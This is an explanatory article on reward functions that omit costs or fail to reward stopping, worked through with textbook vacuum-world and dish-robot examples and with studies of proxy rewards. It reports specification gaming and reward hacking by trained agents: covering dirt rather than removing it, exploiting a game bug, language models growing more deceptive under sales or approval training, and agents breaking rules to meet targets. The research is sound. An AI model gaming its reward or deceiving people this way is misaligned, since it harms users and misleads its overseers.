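# Reward Functions That Omit Costs or Fail to Reward Stopping

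## What a reward function is, and how a vacuum cleaner comes to move for nothing

A reward function is a rule that gives an artificial agent a number at each step. Training or planning then searches for behaviour that makes their total large. Designers use reward functions for robots, game-playing programs and language models, mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error.

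The search selects behaviour only by the reward it earns. If a designer cares about electricity, wear or time but gives them no weight in the reward, the search does not favour behaviour that saves them. It also does not favour a machine that stops if finishing the job earns no more than carrying on. Both omissions are easy to make because a person who asks for a clean floor assumes that the cleaner will not run all night afterwards.

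Three failures recur. An agent is indifferent between stopping and continuing when idleness and pointless activity earn the same reward. It is rewarded for continuing when activity after the job is done earns more than idleness. And a penalty meant to fix either problem can be so large that the agent quits early or does nothing at all. A very small example shows all three.

### A world of two squares

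The vacuum cleaner example comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the third edition, the chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The vacuum cleaner is an agent in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right or suck up dirt. Its simplest rule is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

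Researchers call such a rule a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, distinguishes a deterministic policy, which assigns one action to each state, from a stochastic one, which assigns each action a probability. One complete run, with its states, actions and rewards in order, is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards along it, and designers often discount that sum so that later rewards count for less:

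G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no last step. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

The textbook uses a performance measure, which is the designer's score for a whole course of events. Designers usually get a reward function by splitting such a score into steps, but the two can differ. In one of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent's reward depends only on reaching a goal, while the performance function also subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. A reward function that only approximates what the designer prefers is called a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the usual reason for using one: preferences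 are complex and hard to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation.

Optimising means looking for the policy with the highest expected return. Planning calculates this policy from a full description of the environment, while learning adjusts a policy after experience. A badly written reward function leads both to unwanted behaviour. In a classroom exercise from *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), falling into a pit ends the run, and doing so becomes the best policy once the pit's reward reaches 7.774. With a reward of 20, exact planning went straight for the nearest pit, and a learning agent did the same in all ten repetitions. With a reward of 5, the learner could still end up in the pit, but falling in was no longer the best policy, so the fault lay in the learning. Likewise, an agent that moves for nothing may have learned badly, or it may have learned well from a reward function that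 allows such movement.

### Two agents with the same score

Under the textbook's performance measure, an agent earns one point for each clean square at each step of a 1,000-step run. Clean squares stay clean. If both squares, A and B, are clean at the start, an agent that sits still earns two points a step and ends with 2,000. An agent that shuttles between A and B for the whole run earns the same rewards. Discounting does not separate the two agents, since their rewards are identical at every step. With γ at 0.99 and no final step, each agent's total discounted reward is 200.

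Now deduct one point for each movement. The idle agent still scores 2,000, and the shuttling agent scores 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000.

The first measure neither favours nor penalises pointless movement. Russell and Norvig claim that the simple suck-or-move agent is rational under this measure, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected score, and they add that it "will oscillate needlessly back and forth" once the dirt is gone. Both statements are true, because an agent that ties for the highest expected score is still rational in their sense. The measure also allows other ties. As *Intelligent Agents* points out, an agent that does a mediocre job all the time can match the average cleanliness of one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks.

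When actions tie, the agent's choice depends on things outside the reward function, such as the order in which a planner lists the actions or the habits a learning agent picked up early in training. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) formalizes this, mainly for language models. If two actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small addition to the reward can make one of them the only best action, and the policy changes abruptly. In the vacuum world, a penalty of a thousandth of a point per move leaves the shuttling agent with 1,999 points and the idle agent with 2,000, so idling becomes the unique optimum. An accidental bonus of the same size for each move would instead make endless shuttling the only optimal behaviour.

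Xu also proved a result about cases where the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part. Suppose that in some state the agent reaches, an action is optimal under the training reward and does better on the missing part than the agent's current policy does. Then the current policy is suboptimal under the true reward, even though it is optimal under the training reward. For the vacuum cleaner, the missing part is −1 per move, so shuttling forever is worth −1/(1 − γ) on that part, while pausing for one step and then resuming is worth −γ/(1 − γ). The difference is exactly 1, whatever the discount. Pausing loses no training reward, so a shuttling agent is optimal under the training reward but loses a point of true reward at every step.

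Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe the general case, in which an objective that covers one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the others. They also warn that an optimiser will disrupt the neglected aspects whenever that brings even a tiny advantage on the task. The vacuum cleaner in the two-square world has no incentive to waste electricity, but only because waste happens to bring no such advantage there.

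### Paying for dirt collected

A designer might prefer to reward the machine for the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. *Intelligent Agents* rejects this proposal because a rational agent can clean up the dirt, dump it all on the floor, clean it up again, and so on. A footnote in the first-edition version of the chapter, Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents* (1995), has an earlier form of the example, in which a clever agent brings in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleans it up.

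A numerical example in the two-square world needs one extra action, dumping. Suppose both squares start dirty, the agent starts in A, and the score is based on the state of the floor after each action. Cleaning both squares takes three steps: suck, move, suck.

| Policy over 1,000 steps | One point per clean square per step | The same, minus one per move | One point per piece of dirt collected |
|---|---|---|---|
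| Clean both squares, then do nothing | 1,998 | 1,997 | 2 |
| Clean both squares, then move back and forth | 1,998 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Suck and dump in square A throughout | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Under the last measure, the dumping policy earns 250 times as much reward as one that never dumps, while square B stays dirty all day. No policy earns more, because the agent must spend at least one step dumping or moving between any two collections. Under the clean-floor measure, shuttling only ties with other best policies, so a designer might by luck never see it. Rewarding collection makes continuing strictly better than stopping, so an agent that stops after cleaning is acting suboptimally, and better training will teach it to keep going. Such loops occur in trained agents as well as in textbooks.

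A small penalty for each action does not help either. Suppose the agent loses c points for every action except doing nothing. A cycle of dumping and sucking then earns 1 − 2c, so the agent gains from it until c reaches one half. Moving to square B and cleaning it also takes two actions and earns 1 − 2c. Any penalty large enough to remove the gain from dumping therefore removes the gain from cleaning square B, and the agent cleans only the square it is on and stops. If the penalty exceeds one point per action, the agent does not clean even that square. Penalizing only dumping would work, but the designer would have to anticipate dumping.

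The clean-floor measure works with a much wider range of move penalties. After the agent has cleaned A, moving to B and cleaning it adds 998 points, so any penalty per move between zero and 998 produces an agent that cleans both squares and then stays put. This is the practical reason for the textbook's advice to design measures around what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. Collecting dirt usually leads to a clean floor, but an agent rewarded for collecting dirt can do so without leaving the floor clean. Under the clean-floor measure, dumping dirt lowers the score at once.

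The advice is hard to follow because, as Russell and Norvig conceded in the 1995 footnote, determining how clean a floor is takes more trouble than weighing the dirt. So designers fall back on a sensor, whose reading is again a proxy. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office robot, rewarded for an absence of messes, that covers them with material it cannot see through. Ten years later Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent that did much the same. The world is a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or put a rug over it, and a simple sensor counts the squares where it detects no dirt.

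Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered every patch it stood on and averaged 24.0 on the sensor with nothing delivered to the bin. The other delivered the dirt and averaged 23.9 on the sensor with 3.6 deliveries. Osei then trained a neural network for 500 episodes on the sensor's score, with some extra guidance towards the dirt. It finished with a sensor score of 23, two rugs laid and no deliveries. Covering takes a single action, which random exploration finds quickly, while delivery takes a chain of walking, picking up, walking again and depositing. Because the two behaviours scored about the same, the network learned the one that was easier to find. Osei designed the environment to have this gap between sensor score and deliveries, and trained on one fixed layout, so the result is good evidence of the mechanism but doesn't show how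 common it is.

### Being able to stop, and knowing when

A reward function that makes doing nothing the best choice helps only if the agent can do nothing, and the textbook is slightly inconsistent about whether it can. *Intelligent Agents* includes doing nothing among the available actions when it first describes the vacuum world. But when it lists the assumptions under which the simple agent is rational, it gives Left, Right and Suck as the only actions. A few lines later, it recommends that an agent facing a movement penalty "do nothing" once it is sure that the squares are clean. *The Vacuum World*, the Python notebook that accompanies the book, resolves this by including a fourth action, NoOp, for no operation.

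With three actions and a penalty for moving, the agent's best way to stay put is to run the suction on a clean floor several hundred times. It avoids the movement penalty but runs the suction needlessly, which the designer did not penalize.

Memory matters just as much. The agent's dirt sensor covers only the square it is in, so the reading "in A, clean" is the same whether B is dirty or clean. An agent with no memory must respond to each reading the same way every time, or at random with the same odds. If it moves whenever its square is clean, it shuttles between the squares for ever. Suppose instead that it leaves a clean A but does nothing in a clean B, and that both squares start dirty. If it starts in A, it cleans both squares and stops, scoring the full 1,997 points. If it starts in B, it cleans only B and scores 1,000. The textbook assumes the starting square is unknown, and no memoryless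 policy can clean both squares and then stop from both starting squares, so changing the reward can't produce that behaviour.

In the chapter's exercises, from the online collection also titled *Intelligent Agents*, students consider whether a simple reflex agent, which acts only on its current reading, can be perfectly rational if it loses a point for each move, and what changes if it perceives the state of every square. An agent with only a local sensor needs some memory to be perfectly rational, and remembering whether it has already been in the other square is enough. If it perceives every square, it needs no memory.

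An agent that starts in a clean A and doesn't know whether B is clean has to move once to find out. If B is clean, the agent scores 1,999, one point less than if it had stayed put. If B is dirty, looking gains 998 points. Looking is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of dirt exceeds one in 999. Where clean squares can become dirty again, the textbook advises checking from time to time, so some movement that looks pointless is worth the lost points.

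*The Vacuum World*, a Lisp program used in a 1997 University of Washington course, places the agent in an eight-by-eight grid where each square holds dirt with probability one quarter. It awards 100 points for each piece of dirt, deducts 1 for each step and deducts 1,000 if the agent does not return home. The agent can also shut itself off. Russell and Norvig used almost the same scoring in a 1995 exercise, then asked why a pure reflex agent cannot go home and switch itself off. The reason is again the agent's sensors. In the course code, home is the starting square, so an agent that shuts off whenever it senses a clean home square does so before it has cleaned anything else.

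The code counts the dirt inside the machine, so an agent that emptied itself on the floor would lose points. The scoring therefore doesn't invite dumping, though it resembles the collection measure that does. The agent also loses a point on every step, whether or not it moves. An unexplored square is worth about 25 points on average, which justifies a detour of up to about 25 steps to look at it, and being stranded loses as many points as ten pieces of dirt earn. The design depends on these proportions. If each piece of dirt earned 1 point instead of 100 and nothing else changed, no policy would do better than shutting off at home on the first step, with the rest of the floor untouched.

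## Listing the costs, and what an optimiser does with one left out

Before a designer can put costs in proportion, somebody has to notice them. Six kinds cover most tasks: resources used, wear, time, risk, burdens on other people, and changes to the surroundings. For each entry, the designer asks whether the agent could earn more reward by incurring more of the cost. For a household vacuum cleaner rewarded only for clean floor, the answers might look like this:

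| Kind of cost | Example | How the machine could trade it for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used | Electricity | Stronger suction lifts more dirt per pass |
| Wear | Brushes and motor | Scrubbing harder removes stains sooner |
| Time | Hours before people can use the room | Extra passes pick up the last traces |
| Risk | A fall down the stairs | Cleaning up to the edge covers more floor |
| Burdens on other people | Noise at night | Night shifts add cleaning hours |
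| Changes to the surroundings | A toppled vase | Pushing furniture aside exposes more dirt |

If the agent can gain reward by increasing a cost, the designer needs to include that cost in the reward, set a fixed limit on it, or change the design to remove the option, for example by putting a gate at the top of the stairs. If increasing the cost doesn't affect the reward, as with the machine that shuttles between two clean squares, a small penalty is enough.

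The list should also include costs the designer does not measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways, because monitoring every road is too expensive, and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

Leaving a cost off the list gives it a weight of zero. Suppose the true value of a run is

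V = R − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …

where R is what the task earns, each c is an amount of some cost and each w is how much the designer minds it. An agent trained on R − w₁c₁ behaves exactly as it would if w₂ were zero. Hence the warning from Amodei and colleagues that even a tiny gain on the task outweighs whatever the objective neglects. A human cleaner who hears nothing about the vase still gives it some weight, from general knowledge of vases and owners.

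### Ten units of speed and care

Suppose a robot that carries dishes has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, x, and care, y. The designer values the result at √x + √y, so the first units of each matter most. At present the robot uses 3 units of each and leaves 4 idle, which is worth 3.46. The designer then trains it on speed alone, with a reward of √x. One route it could take is this:

| Stage | Speed | Care | Reward, √x | True value, √x + √y |
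|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| Idle units go to speed | 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| Most care goes to speed | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Highest reward | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Highest true value | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

Training ends with a robot that is worse than the untrained one. Most of the route still looks like progress, because the true value falls below its starting level only when care drops to about a tenth of a unit. The step from (9, 1) to (10, 0) raises the reward by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84. A weaker optimiser that stopped at (9, 1) would have left the designer better off than at the start.

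Even a badly judged weight on care can help a good deal. If the reward is √x + ½√y, the best division is (8, 2), with a true value of 4.24. But a weight of one tenth is too small to matter, because the robot keeps only about 0.1 units of care, roughly the same as with no weight on care.

The form of the reward matters as well as the weights. A designer who writes 1.01x + y has listed both attributes and weighted them almost equally, but a unit of speed always adds slightly more reward than a unit of care, so the highest reward is again at (10, 0). If the true value were x + y, trading care for speed would do no harm. The harm comes from diminishing returns, because the last units of care given up are worth far more than the last units of speed gained.

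### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) puts this argument in general form. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and utility U rises with each one. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible. C rises with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but does not depend on the others. The robot then moves the world along a continuous path of possible states, and the proxy's value approaches the highest level possible.

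Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the path settles at some state, every attribute the reward doesn't mention is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could lower one of those attributes slightly, use what this frees to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher. This is why care falls to zero in the dish-carrying example. They note that such an end state is not necessarily bad.

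The second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for full optimisation of every incomplete proxy to drive utility arbitrarily low, provided the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. For each level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs both help to produce this condition. The dish robot's losses stop at 3.16 because care cannot fall below zero, but a debt or a stock of pollution has no such limit.

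Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can total at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Because well-being is very hard to measure, the designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises this proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other choice of two attributes. If no attribute can go below zero and the proxy is a plain sum, the system ends with about 7.07 of each rewarded attribute and none of the others. Utility is then about 14.1, whereas 5 of each of the four attributes would give 20.

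The theorem assumes that the attributes compete, that the proxy never changes and that the robot optimises it completely. It also covers only proxies that ignore some attribute, and one could object that real designers often include every attribute but simplify the relations between them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case. The agent's value function in the paper rises with every attribute that people care about, but may trade them off at different rates than people would. The paper proves that for any point on the frontier of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls, some such function leads the agent there. So if people would hate one of those points, an agent that values everything they care about could still settle on it. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent values both meals served and customer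 satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The reward 1.01x + y gives up care in the same way. The result proves that bad trade-offs exist but, as Cross and colleagues say, not how likely training is to produce one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. The first is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level. From (3, 3), the dish robot could then use only the 4 idle units and would stop at (7, 3), worth 4.38. Every gain in reward is then a real gain, though the result is slightly below 4.47. It is difficult to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed, and penalties for unforeseen side effects are meant to solve this problem.

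The second remedy is to let the designer replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one, and the safest policy is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an attribute only when that is necessary to raise a rewarded one. The designer should then reward the attributes with the greatest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility per unit of constraint used. At (7, 3), one more unit of care is worth more than one more unit of speed, so the designer should reward care until the robot reaches (5, 5) and then stop it. If the designer reacts slowly, the robot continues towards (0, 10).

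The combination rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes together at each stage and freezes the rest. It converges on the best possible state, but it needs the assumptions of both remedies. Both also place heavy demands on the person, who must know how much each neglected attribute currently matters and keep the power to intervene.

### What trained agents did

In 2022, Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards and tested them on trained agents in four simulated settings: motorway traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the flaws into three types. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right concerns but gives them the wrong relative weights. In an ontological error, it uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. In an error of scope, it measures the right thing over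 too small an area or period.

As the agents' neural networks grew, five of the nine proxies led to low true reward and the other four did not. In four of those five, true reward fell suddenly at some threshold of network size. The clearest case is the merging traffic, where the proxy rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let their cars join the motorway, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the stopped cars made average commuting time much worse.

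The pandemic agent could tighten, relax or maintain social distancing. Its reward covered public health and the economy but left out political cost, an omission that Pan and colleagues class as an ontological error. Larger networks imposed restrictions sooner than smaller ones, before intensive-care units had begun to fill. This kept both illness and the average severity of restrictions low, so the policy did very well on health and the economy. The researchers still counted it as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may provoke unrest, and their true reward included that political cost.

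The choice of true reward matters just as much in the glucose setting. Pan and colleagues rewarded an agent for lowering a patient's health risk, then judged it by the financial cost to a patient who struggles to pay. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the larger networks' safer treatment cost more overall. Later researchers reversed the roles. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy prioritises financial cost and the true reward is a standard measure of health risk. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that an agent optimising its proxy in this environment drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

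Checking whether a proxy rises and falls with the true reward is not a reliable way to spot a bad one. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation on 30 runs per network and found that it was positive in most of the cases where the agent went wrong. Only one of the traffic proxies showed a negative correlation. The check covers only behaviour the designer has already seen, and further training can lead the agent to behave in new ways.

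Newer tests use language models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about eight billion parameters each to win sales, votes or social-media engagement from simulated audiences. In one method, the model wrote several messages and was trained to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred, so accuracy mattered only to the extent that the audience noticed it. El and Zou then checked for five kinds of harmful content, such as misrepresented products and disinformation. Four became more common in both models and the fifth in one, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The harm falls mainly on the public, so it belongs under burdens on other people.

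The effect is smaller than the percentages in the abstract suggest. The largest rise, 188.6%, took one model's rate of disinformation in social-media posts from 1.66% to 4.79%. The other model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training. In sales, one version of the first model misrepresented products 1.43% of the time, compared with 0.91%, but its win rate against the untrained model hardly moved. That result doesn't quite fit the idea that a model gives up accuracy to make more sales.

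*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found a smaller shift. Its models deceived customers in 21% of cases before training, in 23–25% after training directed at business results, and in 17–18% after training directed at honesty. A short, 50-step run of online reinforcement learning made no clear difference. The increase after business training is in the same direction as El and Zou's result, and the drop after honesty training is what one would expect from giving the missing term some weight. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human approval increased deceptive claims most where the model had no information about the truth.

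A model may recognise a cost and still incur it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 language models on 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one version of each scenario, the instructions state only an ideal value for the target. Models that broke the rules often judged their own conduct unethical when asked afterwards.

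Recent evidence is mixed on whether greater capability makes the problem worse. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller drop on the hidden ones, though none eliminated it. This need not contradict Pan and colleagues, who enlarged networks that had only the proxy to learn from, whereas a strong language model can often infer what a test is for. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) still found a threshold in one environment, where models began to exploit a flawed test only past a certain scale.

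### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Managers faced this problem long before programmers did. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updated from a 1975 article) collects examples from organisations. One insurance company wanted to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. Patients complained about underpayment but not about overpayment, so the staff adopted the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

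The same company gave outstanding workers a rise of 5%, most others 4% and the grossly negligent 3%. But a worker who was absent or late three times within six months lost the whole rise. Doing excellent rather than ordinary work was therefore worth one percentage point, while good attendance was worth four or five, and Kerr reports that the company got good attendance.

Kerr also describes a case in Broward County, Florida, where psychiatrists who examined people for mental competence earned $325 if they found the person incapacitated and $125 if they did not. Of 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees may well have contributed, but families probably bring such proceedings mostly when the person is clearly incapacitated, and Kerr doesn't compare the county with one that paid the same fee for either finding.

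Kerr attributes these failures partly to a fondness for simple, countable standards and partly to some parts of a job being easier to see than others. Both causes apply to reward functions, as does his advice that managers begin by finding out what they currently reward, which often differs from what they assume.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the economics. In their model a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers paid by the piece may neglect quality or, if the employer monitors quality, the care of the machines. With two tasks, of which only the first is measurable, the best rate of pay for it is proportional to

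B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the worker's cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less for the measured task, possibly nothing. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more for the measured task.

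In one version, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all their effort into punctuality, so the best contract is a flat fee. In the dish-carrying example, a bonus for speed produces (10, 0), but a worker on a flat wage has no reason to prefer one division of effort to another and will agree to a request for (5, 5).

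A trained agent differs from this worker in two ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and will direct it as the employer asks. An agent trained on a flat reward learns nothing from it, because every policy earns the same amount. Their worker also finds effort unpleasant beyond some point and stops when the pay no longer makes up for it. An artificial agent has no such cost unless the designer adds one, so it may continue long after a person would have stopped.

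Firms also use many non-financial instruments, and Holmström (2016) describes in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* how his research moved towards them from pay. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises later writers on management for reducing Kerr's reward systems to pay schemes. Kerr concedes that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about their work without any formal reward. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, go further and argue that an organisation with contradictory goals may be right to reward one and hope for the other. That can work when people have their own reasons to pursue the second goal, but an agent trained from scratch on the first goal has no such reasons.

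Language models fall in between. They start reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training and can follow a request even when doing so earns no reward. This may be why even the models trained for sales seldom lied about the products.

Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other suggestions are easier to apply to artificial agents. An employer who cannot measure a neglected task can forbid the activities that compete with it, and a designer can remove an action from the agent's options. An employer can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another. If a separate machine looks after the batteries, the cleaning machine cannot sacrifice the batteries' condition to get a cleaner floor.

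### Costs that can stay off the list

Omitting a cost does not change which policy is best if the cost is the same under every policy. A policy's true value is its reward minus the omitted cost, and subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the case of a score that is always too high by the same amount. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers then does no systematic damage, however many there are. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some other errors slow learning even though they leave the ranking intact.

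The simplest example of a constant cost is one the agent cannot affect. The rent on the building, for instance, is the same however the vacuum cleaner moves. Whether the agent can affect a cost depends on what the agent can do, so the designer should check the list again when the machine gets an arm or a network connection.

An omitted cost is also harmless if it falls whenever the reward rises. A delivery robot rewarded for short routes saves electricity too, provided it can't shorten its journeys by driving faster up steep hills. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the reward and the score rose together. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where they survived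 without shooting or advancing. The relation has to hold for everything the agent can do, including whatever it discovers late in training.

Steady costs need rechecking when the agent controls how long the run lasts, because the total depends on the run's length. A cleaning robot that draws the same current every minute uses ten times as much electricity in a hundred minutes as in ten.

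## Deciding how the task ends and what ending is worth

How long a run lasts depends on how the designer lets it end. A terminal state ends the run when a particular event happens in the task, such as the robot returning to its dock or falling down the stairs. A time limit ends the run after a fixed number of steps, whatever the robot is doing. A continuing task, such as keeping a building warm, has no last step.

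Standard algorithms treat a terminal state as one the agent never leaves, earning zero at every later step. This lets one formula for the return cover every kind of task. It also means that an agent that ends a run early gets zero instead of whatever the remaining steps would have earned. If those steps would have earned less than zero, the agent gains by ending early, even if the run ends in failure.

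### Adding the same amount to every step

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward at every step. Without discounting, a run of T steps gains cT. If all runs have the same length, they gain the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. It also stays the same in a discounted continuing task, where every policy gains c/(1 − γ). But if the agent can influence when the run ends, a positive constant favors longer runs and a negative one favors shorter runs.

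Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where adding a constant to the reward for every step reverses the task. In their grid world, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. If 2 points are added to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, and every optimal policy avoids the goal.

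The same thing happens to a household robot that earns a fixed amount per step and nothing else:

| What the robot does | Steps | −1 per step | 0 per step | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls down the stairs | 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cleans the floor and docks | 60 | −60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wanders until the time limit | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Cleaning and docking is not the best choice in any column. Discounting narrows the gaps but doesn't change the order. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 4.9 points over 5 steps, 45.3 over 60 and almost 100 over 1,000.

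Adding the constant changes the best policy only because the designer adds it to the rewards before the end and leaves the rewards after the end at zero. If the agent also collected the constant at every step after the end, every run would gain 100c and the best policy would stay the same.

### How large a finishing reward has to be

Most designers also give a reward for finishing. Suppose the agent can finish now for a single reward F, or earn r per step for n steps and then finish. Waiting is worth

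r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿF

and subtracting F gives the gain from waiting:

(1 − γⁿ) × (r/(1 − γ) − F)

The first factor is always positive, so waiting any number of steps increases the return whenever r/(1 − γ) is greater than F. If waiting one step increases the return, waiting forever increases it more.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, earning a reward of r per step forever is worth 100r, so an immediate reward for finishing must exceed that. A robot that gets 1 point per step for a clean floor and 50 points for ending the task by docking will never dock. A docking reward of 150 works at 0.99 but fails if someone later raises γ to 0.999, because continuing is then worth 1,000.

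When finishing earns nothing, only the sign of the per-step reward r matters. The agent does best by delaying if r is positive and by ending the task as quickly as possible if r is negative, and it is indifferent if r is zero. If r is zero and the finishing reward F is positive, discounting gives the agent a slight incentive to finish sooner, since each step of delay reduces the discounted value of F by 1%. Without discounting, the agent is indifferent about when it finishes, as long as it does.

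The quickest way for the robot to end the task may be to fail. In the table's −1 column, it scores −5 if it falls down the stairs and −60 if it docks. A reward of 10 for docking raises the docking score only to −50. Without discounting, the robot scores higher by finishing its work only if the reward for docking and the penalty for falling add up to more than 55 points.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested this in a simulated task where the agent balances a double pendulum and the run ends when it falls. The original reward is positive and at most 10 points a step, so subtracting 10 makes it negative. Kobayashi trained 12 models for each combination of algorithm and reward. In one simulator, subtracting 10 lowered the first algorithm's average score from 5,500.9 points to 35.6, and the second's from 8,662.3 to 35.5. At up to 10 points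 a step, the lower scores amount to about four steps of balancing.

The agents trained on the shifted reward did learn, but that reward favours falling early. The best scores in the study come to about 9.4 points a step, so after the shift even near-perfect balancing loses 0.6 points a step, or about 60 points over an endless run with γ at 0.99. Falling within four steps loses only about 4 points. Kobayashi remarks that such an offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that is true only when the agent can't change the length of the run.

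A real robot behaved the same way. It hung from a bar and had to swing as widely as possible with its joints moving together, under a reward that was always negative. A run counted as a failure if a motor drew more than one ampere. When the value after failure was set to zero, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible.

Kobayashi's remedy gives every ending a low value instead of zero. Under the negative reward, the pendulum scores rose to 6,019.9 and 8,132.1, and the robot learned to swing. But the method also undervalues successful endings, and it slowed learning in one task where an arm had to reach a target. A designer who knows which endings are failures can avoid this by penalizing only those endings.

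### Policies that are certain to finish

In 1991, Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis worked out the conditions under which the best policy also finishes the task. They studied stochastic shortest path problems, in which an agent tries to reach a terminal state at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. A cost here is a negative reward. A policy is proper if it is certain to reach the terminal state eventually from every starting state, and improper otherwise.

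Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, restates their conditions for a finite set of states and actions. The conditions are that the terminal state has zero cost and the agent cannot leave it, that at least one proper policy exists, and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state. Under these conditions, an optimal policy exists, it is proper, and standard planning methods find it.

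In an example Hansen takes from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, an agent can leave for the terminal state at a cost of 2 or stay where it is at a cost of 1 per step. Staying forever has an infinite total cost, so the agent leaves at once. If there were no exit, no proper policy would exist, and changing the costs could not make the agent finish. The designer would have to add an exit or a time limit.

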